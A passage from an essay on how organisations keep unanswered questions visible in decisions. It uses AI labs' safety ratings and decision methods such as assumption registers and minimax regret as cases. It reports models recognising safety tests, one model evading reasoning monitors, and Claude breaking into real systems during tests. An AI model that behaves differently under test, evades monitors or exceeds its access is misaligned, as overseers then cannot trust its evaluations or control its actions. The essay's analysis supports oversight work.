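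That could be the right decision. The sandbox results had improved, and "low" may cover a wide enough range to allow for some extra doubt. But the ratings have no numbers attached, so nobody outside the company can work out how much weight the doubt received. If "very low" meant one chance in 10,000 and "low" one in 1,000, a reader could ask whether test results from a model that recognises tests support the lower figure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them lead to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

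A summary can even misstate the rating it reports. For 16 days in June, the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card gave the alignment risk as "low", while the relevant section gave it as "very low". Unlike the summary of the Iraq estimate, this one was more cautious than the analysis. Anthropic (2026) then corrected the summary to "very low", but three months later it raised the rating to "low".

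OpenAI reported a similar doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

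Readers need both findings, because the same score is weaker evidence when the model recognises tests more often. A company might hope to compensate by monitoring models in use, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among OpenAI's checks. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

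### A case where doubt decided the matter

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Earlier models had been clearly below it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was applying the stricter protections as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 needed them. These protections included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

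Under this rule, the company didn't have to settle the question before acting. Suppose the protections lose 1 unit of value but would prevent a loss of 50 if the model were dangerous. They are worth having at any credence in danger above 0.02, so the company needn't find out whether the right credence is 0.1 or 0.6. The rule treats the danger as certain, whereas a strict expected-value calculation would weight it by its probability, but this error does little harm.

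Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The 2025 version committed the company to keeping risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow unless others do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace of development. The new version also uses yes-or-no thresholds less and overall arguments about risk more.

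The new version includes a standing commitment to maintain or improve the Opus 4 protections. Since the company would keep them either way, it no longer matters much whether Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold.

The effect of uncertainty now depends on the threshold. The sabotage threshold applies as soon as it is *plausible* that AI systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, so a company that is unsure must still make a safety argument. The automated research threshold applies only if the company *determines* that one of its conditions holds, so a company that is unsure can continue as before.

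This difference mattered in November. METR had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. One of Anthropic's conditions is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since, according to the policy, researchers can become twice as productive without progress going twice as fast. But under a rule like the one in 2025, Anthropic would have had to show that it was safely below 2, which is hard to do when the estimate is 1.9 and the true figure could be 3.

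Precautions are also harder to design for evaluation awareness than they were for weapons. Anthropic could add filters to Opus 4 and still sell it. But if it acted as though Mythos 5.2 had failed its alignment tests, it might have to restrict the model's work inside the company and so lose a lot of help with its own research.

### What the outside checks cover

Outside evaluators had more access to AI companies in autumn 2026 than ever before. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They publish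 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Reviewers with the level of access that bank examiners have could use it just to rerun tests, which would repeat any error that the tests share. They could also review a company's assumptions, as METR has already done. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this, and listed problems with the argument's rigour and with Anthropic's interpretation of its results. Access like that of bank examiners should make more reviews of this kind possible.

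Having to show material to an outsider can also improve a company's own checks. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that assembling material for METR in August led staff to discover that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

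Whether OpenAI's assessors would question the assumptions behind its tests depends on the scope each has agreed with the company. An assessor asked to test for one dangerous capability would have no obvious reason to examine what the whole set of tests assumes. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, and since April the company has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest in how the company is run, request one. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which may catch errors but can't provide independent evidence that models like Claude are safe.

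The newest of these checks is also the least defined. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due at the end of January 2027. Auditors who checked only whether a company had run its listed tests would have approved much of the Nimrod paperwork.

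### The companies' defence

Most of what outsiders know about evaluation awareness comes from the companies. Anthropic chose to score it, published an unflattering rise from 35% to 43%, and let a government institute test the model before release. OpenAI published its finding about monitors. A company that wanted the question forgotten would be unlikely to do these things.

Developers would never release a model if they had to answer every question first, and drug companies and aircraft makers don't meet that standard either. Delaying a release also might not do much to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In its August report, Anthropic argues that such harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If that is right, withholding a model from customers while staff keep using it leaves most of this risk in place. The earlier decision to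 use the model internally would then matter more, and Anthropic has a review for that decision too.

These are good replies to the charge of concealment and to the view that an open question should by itself stop a release. They are less persuasive about the rating, because a company can publish a caveat and still make the same decision it would have made without one. Evaluation awareness counts towards the rating only if some level of it, or some measured effect on behaviour, would have led Anthropic to rate Mythos 5.2 differently.

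By the three-part test, the companies have not treated the broad question as settled. The question fails the first part because Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI were all working on it in late 2026. The second part is partly met, since a rating of "low" depends on tests being informative, but also on monitoring and on experience with earlier models. The third part is met because nobody has adequate evidence that tests predict the behaviour of models that recognise they are being tested, and peralice's small experiment gives some evidence that they do not.

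The narrower question of how much suspicion changes this model's behaviour is more of a borderline case. Anthropic had studied it in earlier models by suppressing the relevant activity but, if cheema is right, published little or nothing comparable for Mythos 5.2. If the company did not do so because it ran short of time before the launch, it set the question aside and then issued a rating that depended on the answer.

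## Methods for keeping open questions in decisions

Most methods for keeping a question open are simple. For example, a company that runs out of time before a launch can write down which question it skipped and which decisions now depend on the answer. That takes minutes, even if answering the question would take a year. Few of these methods have much evidence behind them, and one of the best known has done badly in trials.

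### Marking an unproved step

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, lets a mathematician write the keyword "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't proved yet. It provisionally accepts the step and checks the rest of the proof. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, recommends treating other arguments the same way, such as an argument about which work would do the most good. Someone can begin with the whole argument as one big "sorry", split it into steps, and replace each "sorry" with a reason when she finds one. Until then, she can still believe the conclusion. She can even fill a gap with "I believe this because an expert does", since she then knows what kind of news should change her mind.

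The case for technical research on AI safety persuaded Shlegeris as soon as he heard it, and he saw its gaps only later. One gap was the unsupported assumption that researchers could do useful work before they knew much about how powerful AI would be built. He still thinks the conclusion was right.

Marking open questions is a remedy for lost hedges, but even in the proof assistant Lean, later results don't automatically carry the mark. Lean warns the user about a theorem whose own proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, but not about a later theorem that uses it. The user has to ask for the list of axioms behind the later theorem, which will reveal the gap however many steps back it is.

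A planner can state an open question as a condition in the conclusion, as mathematicians do with unproved conjectures: "If the safety tests predict behaviour in real use, the next system does not need a supervised trial." A colleague could still cut the condition, but she would have to notice that she was removing the only reason for skipping the trial. Nobody seems to have tested whether hedges written this way are kept more often than ordinary ones.

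### Writing assumptions down

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, US agencies began to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to expose weak reasoning, much more often. *Key Assumptions Check* summarises the CIA's instructions for one of these techniques, the key assumptions check. Analysts write down their current conclusion, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, including unstated ones, and challenge each premise. They then keep a short list of the premises the conclusion needs.

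The check targets layering. In the 2002 estimate, the list should have included "the truck at al Musayyib was there because of chemical weapons", so that readers could see how much depended on it. That premise is easy to name in hindsight, but analysts who had never doubted that Iraq had such weapons might not have thought to list it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question because it presupposes an answer. It also tells analysts to periodically review the quality of their information, "to prevent assumptions or weak judgments from becoming fact over time", and to record their evaluations so that they don't forget earlier concerns.

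In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that only six of 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 used any structured technique. One of the six was built around an assumptions check. Its writers named four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for each, and considered what would follow if it was wrong or no longer true. Artner and colleagues thought this worked well for specialists, but probably not for a senior official who wanted a single forecast. This is a problem because doubts fail to reach senior officials more often than other readers.

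The agencies weren't measuring whether any of this improved their analysis. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, a guide that recommends the method to product teams, acknowledges that no controlled study has isolated its effect.

RAND, a research institute, developed a fuller procedure for the US Army. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

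1. List the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually help to keep an assumption true.
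5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for an assumption's failure.

For someone driving to a restaurant in an unreliable car, having the car repaired is a shaping action and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. The invented laboratory could shape its assumption by making the safety tests more like real use, and hedge by keeping the staff and software needed to run a supervised trial at short notice.

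The procedure is meant to stop organisations from forgetting the assumptions behind their plans. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes how organisations carry out a successful plan, forget the assumptions that made it work, and keep relying on them through standard procedures that nobody feels able to question.

RAND designed the method for assumptions about the future, such as whether the economy will keep growing. The laboratory's assumption that its tests predict behaviour is already true or false, so a signpost for it is useful only if somebody is watching a place where a failure would show.

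Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, so he offers examples instead. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative, so the exercise made the downturn less surprising but did not fully prepare the company for it. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and proposed asking whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since planners may also find a method useful because it reassures them.

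### A register entry for the laboratory

An assumption register is a list of the unanswered questions that an organisation's decisions rely on. The laboratory's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do safety-test scores predict the rate of harmful behaviour in the first year of use? |
| Status | Set aside, not answered |
| Credence | 0.5 that they predict it well, 0.3 that they catch only some kinds of failure, 0.2 that they predict nothing |
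| Reason for stopping | The study needed four people for a year, and other work was more urgent. There were no results. |
| Decision that relies on it | Whether the next system needs a supervised trial. Cutting the trial gains 10 if the tests predict well and loses 40 otherwise. |
| Rule for now | Keep the trial unless the credence in "predict well" rises above 0.8 |
| Owner | Whoever is deputy head of testing |
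| Reopening conditions | Someone proposes to cut the trial; three planned releases would use the answer; a customer reports a failure that the tests should have caught |
| Next review | 1 March, if none of these has happened |

The 0.8 is the credence at which cutting the trial breaks even, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. The condition about three releases comes from the value of information. With a certain answer, the laboratory would cut the trial only if the tests predict well, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 per release. A study that costs 12 is therefore worth doing for three releases but not for two.

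The entry records why work stopped so that a newcomer can see that the cancellation wasn't evidence about the answer. Its owner is a post rather than a named person because people leave. The most important condition for reopening the question is a proposal to cut the trial, because the planners would then have returned to this entry before writing their sentence.

### Arguing the other side

A register does little for people who are already sure of the answer, because they won't think to list the question. Several methods therefore make people argue against their own view.

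*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports the best-known trial. In one experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read evidence on both sides. The researchers asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The other experiment dealt with how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, but the result makes sense, since most people already think they are being fair. At the laboratory, someone pleased with a test result could ask which faults she would have looked for if the system had failed.

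The technique also somewhat reduces anchoring. In two studies, one of them with experts, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000, *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*) found that people relied less on an anchor after thinking of reasons why it was inappropriate.

A more recent trial, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, found a weaker effect. People rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation, but made no clear difference to their service rating. The effect on cost was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction.

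*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an opposing possibility may simply settle midway between it and their original view. If so, considering the opposite would help an engineer who assigns a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5, but harm one whose evidence does support 0.9.

People may keep believing a false claim after it has been corrected. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 504 of 876 people changed their opinion after reading misinformation. After the researchers retracted it, 364 of them still leaned toward the misinformation. If the laboratory deleted the planners' sentence, many people who had already read it might still believe it.

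In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why before anyone speaks. The laboratory's team would imagine that the next system had harmed customers after passing every test. Because people write alone, nobody can mistake a colleague's silence for confidence. Psychologists have found that people think of more reasons for an event when they imagine it has certainly happened, though more reasons don't necessarily lead to a better plan.

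A red team is a group whose job is to defeat a plan or a system. Here it might try to build a system that passes the safety tests and then misbehaves in ordinary use. If it succeeds, the question is still open. If it fails, that is evidence for the tests, but how strong depends on how skilled the team was.

Appointing one person as devil's advocate is less promising. According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies have found that this doesn't necessarily make a group re-examine its assumptions and sometimes makes it more confident in the view it already preferred. Perhaps the members feel they have dealt with the objections.

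### A technique that failed its trials

Analysis of competing hypotheses is the most thoroughly tested of the intelligence techniques. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the pieces of evidence down the side. She rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. She then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the fewest points against it.

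This rule can give strange results. An explanation with four pieces of strong support and one strong objection scores −2, so it ranks below one with almost no support and one mild objection, which scores −1.

Researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. They trained a random half to use it and let the others work as they liked. The task was to estimate how likely a fictional person was to belong to each of four tribes, given the size of the tribes and 12 facts about the person. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group. The untrained analysts' estimates were off by 21 percentage points on average and the trained analysts' by 26, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the technique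 helped.

Simple arithmetic did much better. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four numbers just enough to make them add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. When they also averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, it fell by 61%, although averaging would reduce the error of almost any noisy set of numbers.

The trial may be somewhat unfair to the technique, because four-fifths of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table without being told to. But other trials also give little encouragement. In one with 191 law students, those who used the technique judged a suspect's guilt no differently from those who didn't. A review of six experiments concluded that it has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory. (One of the two reviewers had helped to run the British trial.)

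Artner and colleagues summarise older tests of related techniques, which had mixed results. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.

The poor results of these techniques show that a procedure can seem obviously sensible and spread through a whole profession without improving judgment. They don't show that writing assumptions down is useless, because the techniques are mostly ways of weighing evidence, but nobody has yet shown that registers improve judgment.

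### Acting without an answer

The laboratory still has to decide about the trial, whatever its register contains. Its staff can compare expected values if they can defend a credence of 0.5. Without a number they can defend, they may be tempted to act as if the most likely answer were true.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that it isn't necessary to pick one answer when the evidence doesn't settle which theory is right. Doing so would be a case of what he calls "incredible certitude". The practices that produce it include conventional certitude, where people generally accept a prediction that isn't necessarily true, and wishful extrapolation, where they use untenable assumptions to extend a finding to new situations. He also blames incentives. Scientists reward strong new findings, and the public rewards simple analyses with a clear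 recommendation, so researchers assume more than they can defend.

Manski's alternative is partial identification, which means working out the range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow. Suppose the laboratory can read 80% of customers' conversations with its system and finds harm in 1% of them. The other 20% are private. If it assumes nothing about those, the overall rate of harm could be anywhere from

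0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0% = 0.8%

to

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

Many researchers would assume that the private conversations are like the rest and report exactly 1%. A weaker assumption, that harm is at most five times as common in private, gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8%. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. If the laboratory would make the same decision at any rate below 2%, it needs only the weaker assumption.

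When the range includes answers that call for different decisions, Manski recommends minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for whatever is actually true. The rule is to find each choice's largest possible regret and take the choice for which this is smallest:

min_c max_s [ max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

Here *c* is the choice under consideration, *s* is a possible state of the world, *d* ranges over all the available choices, and *w* is the value of a choice in a given state. For the laboratory:

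| | Tests predict well | Tests mislead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trial | Value 10, regret 0 | Value −40, regret 40 | 40 |
| Keep the trial | Value 0, regret 10 | Value 0, regret 0 | 10 |

The laboratory should keep the trial, and nobody had to decide how likely the tests are to mislead.

People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would also keep the trial here. But if cutting the trial would gain 60 instead of 10, keeping it would have a possible regret of 60 and cutting it only 40, so minimax regret would favour cutting. Maximin would still keep the trial, because it doesn't count missed gains.

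The laboratory could also cut the trial for only a share *x* of its customers. Its regret would then be 10(1 − *x*) if the tests predict well and 40*x* if they mislead. The larger of these is smallest at *x* = 0.2, where both are 8. This is less than the maximum regret of 10 from keeping the trial for everyone. The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of customers, so it would be a bad guide if one customer's system could do enormous damage.

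Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy. Several dozen groups run different climate models, and nobody can say which is best. Researchers usually combine the models' forecasts into one. Manski and his colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for a policy that would not turn out too badly under any of them.

Minimax regret ignores credences even when people have good ones. At a credence of 0.95 that the tests predict well, cutting the trial has an expected value of 7.5, but the rule still favors keeping it. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan to drop all checks, worth 60 if the tests predict well and −100 if they mislead. Keeping the trial now has a maximum regret of 60 and cutting it has one of 50, so the rule favors cutting the trial, even though nothing about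 the tests or the trial has changed. The rule is therefore best used only when nobody can defend a credence, and the list of options needs as much scrutiny as the list of possible answers.

### What the methods cost

The Nimrod's safety case was in part a register of open hazards, but officials signed it without reading it carefully. Analysts can also list assumptions without examining them. Artner and colleagues found that many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, open with a list of key assumptions but don't consider any alternatives. They warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if analysts treat them as boxes to tick.

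A longer list makes this worse. If two people spend half a day on each entry every quarter, forty entries take 160 working days a year and ten take 40. It is better to list only questions that a current decision depends on and that could plausibly turn out either way. To choose them, the laboratory could ask its staff how much each answer would change their minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AI risk. It should also require a written reply to the entry before anyone can approve a plan to cut the trial.

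It is hard for researchers to build on earlier work if anyone can reopen any question at any time. A reasonable rule would require whoever wants to reopen a question to point to something that has changed, such as new evidence, higher stakes or a cheaper way to study it. Unease alone wouldn't count, although someone who feels uneasy can usually turn that into a specific doubt with an afternoon to look into the question.

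A written credence can anchor later reviewers. *The debiasing paradox*, about Chinese and American courts, argues that official guidance meant to make judgments consistent can anchor judges because it is specific, prominent and authoritative. A figure of 0.5 in an official register has the same qualities. A reviewer can partly protect herself by writing down her own estimate before opening the entry.

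Opponents can also exploit visible doubt. Tobacco companies spent decades stressing what scientists did not yet know about smoking and cancer. A laboratory that publishes its register may look less safe than a rival that keeps none, and its lawyers may worry that a recorded probability of 0.5 will be used against it in court after an accident. Manski replies that scientists should admit uncertainty if they want people to trust their claims. That is right in the long run, but it doesn't help a company that loses customers now. Giving numbers helps a little, because opponents can read "uncertain" as 0.5 or 0.99, whichever suits them. The laboratory could also keep the full register private and show it to outside assessors.

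### When to close a question

A question is answered when there is adequate, though not necessarily conclusive, evidence from a source that doesn't share the suspected fault, and later staff can find that evidence. Suppose an outside group follows similar systems for a year, and its results raise the laboratory's credence that the tests predict well to 0.97. Cutting the trial is now worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 8.5. Knowing for certain whether the tests predict well would add only 1.2 per release, a tenth of what the study costs, so the laboratory can close the question and cut the trial. It should still record which systems the evidence covers, because a new kind of system might recognise tests that the old ones didn't.

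A group may also stop tracking an unanswered question once no decision relies on it. The group should then mark the entry "retired" and leave the credence unchanged. Marking it "resolved" would repeat the planners' mistake of treating an unanswered question as settled.

### Who could do what

An individual researcher can read the original source for the two or three claims her conclusion depends on, and say in her paper which others she took on trust. When she abandons a project, she can write a paragraph explaining why she stopped and whether she had found anything. At the laboratory, a paragraph like that would have shown the planners that the study had no results.

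Funders see many proposals, so they are well placed to notice when several rest on the same untested claim and to pay for one good test of it. They could also run a trial of assumption registers, which this subject lacks. A funder could ask a random half of its grant holders to keep registers. After three years, assessors who don't know which grant holders were asked could count how many decisions in each group relied on claims without evidence.

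A company can assign each entry to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. It can also decide before testing a model which results would change its rating. If Anthropic had published a threshold for evaluation awareness before testing Mythos 5.2, outsiders could have checked whether the model's score of 43% crossed it.
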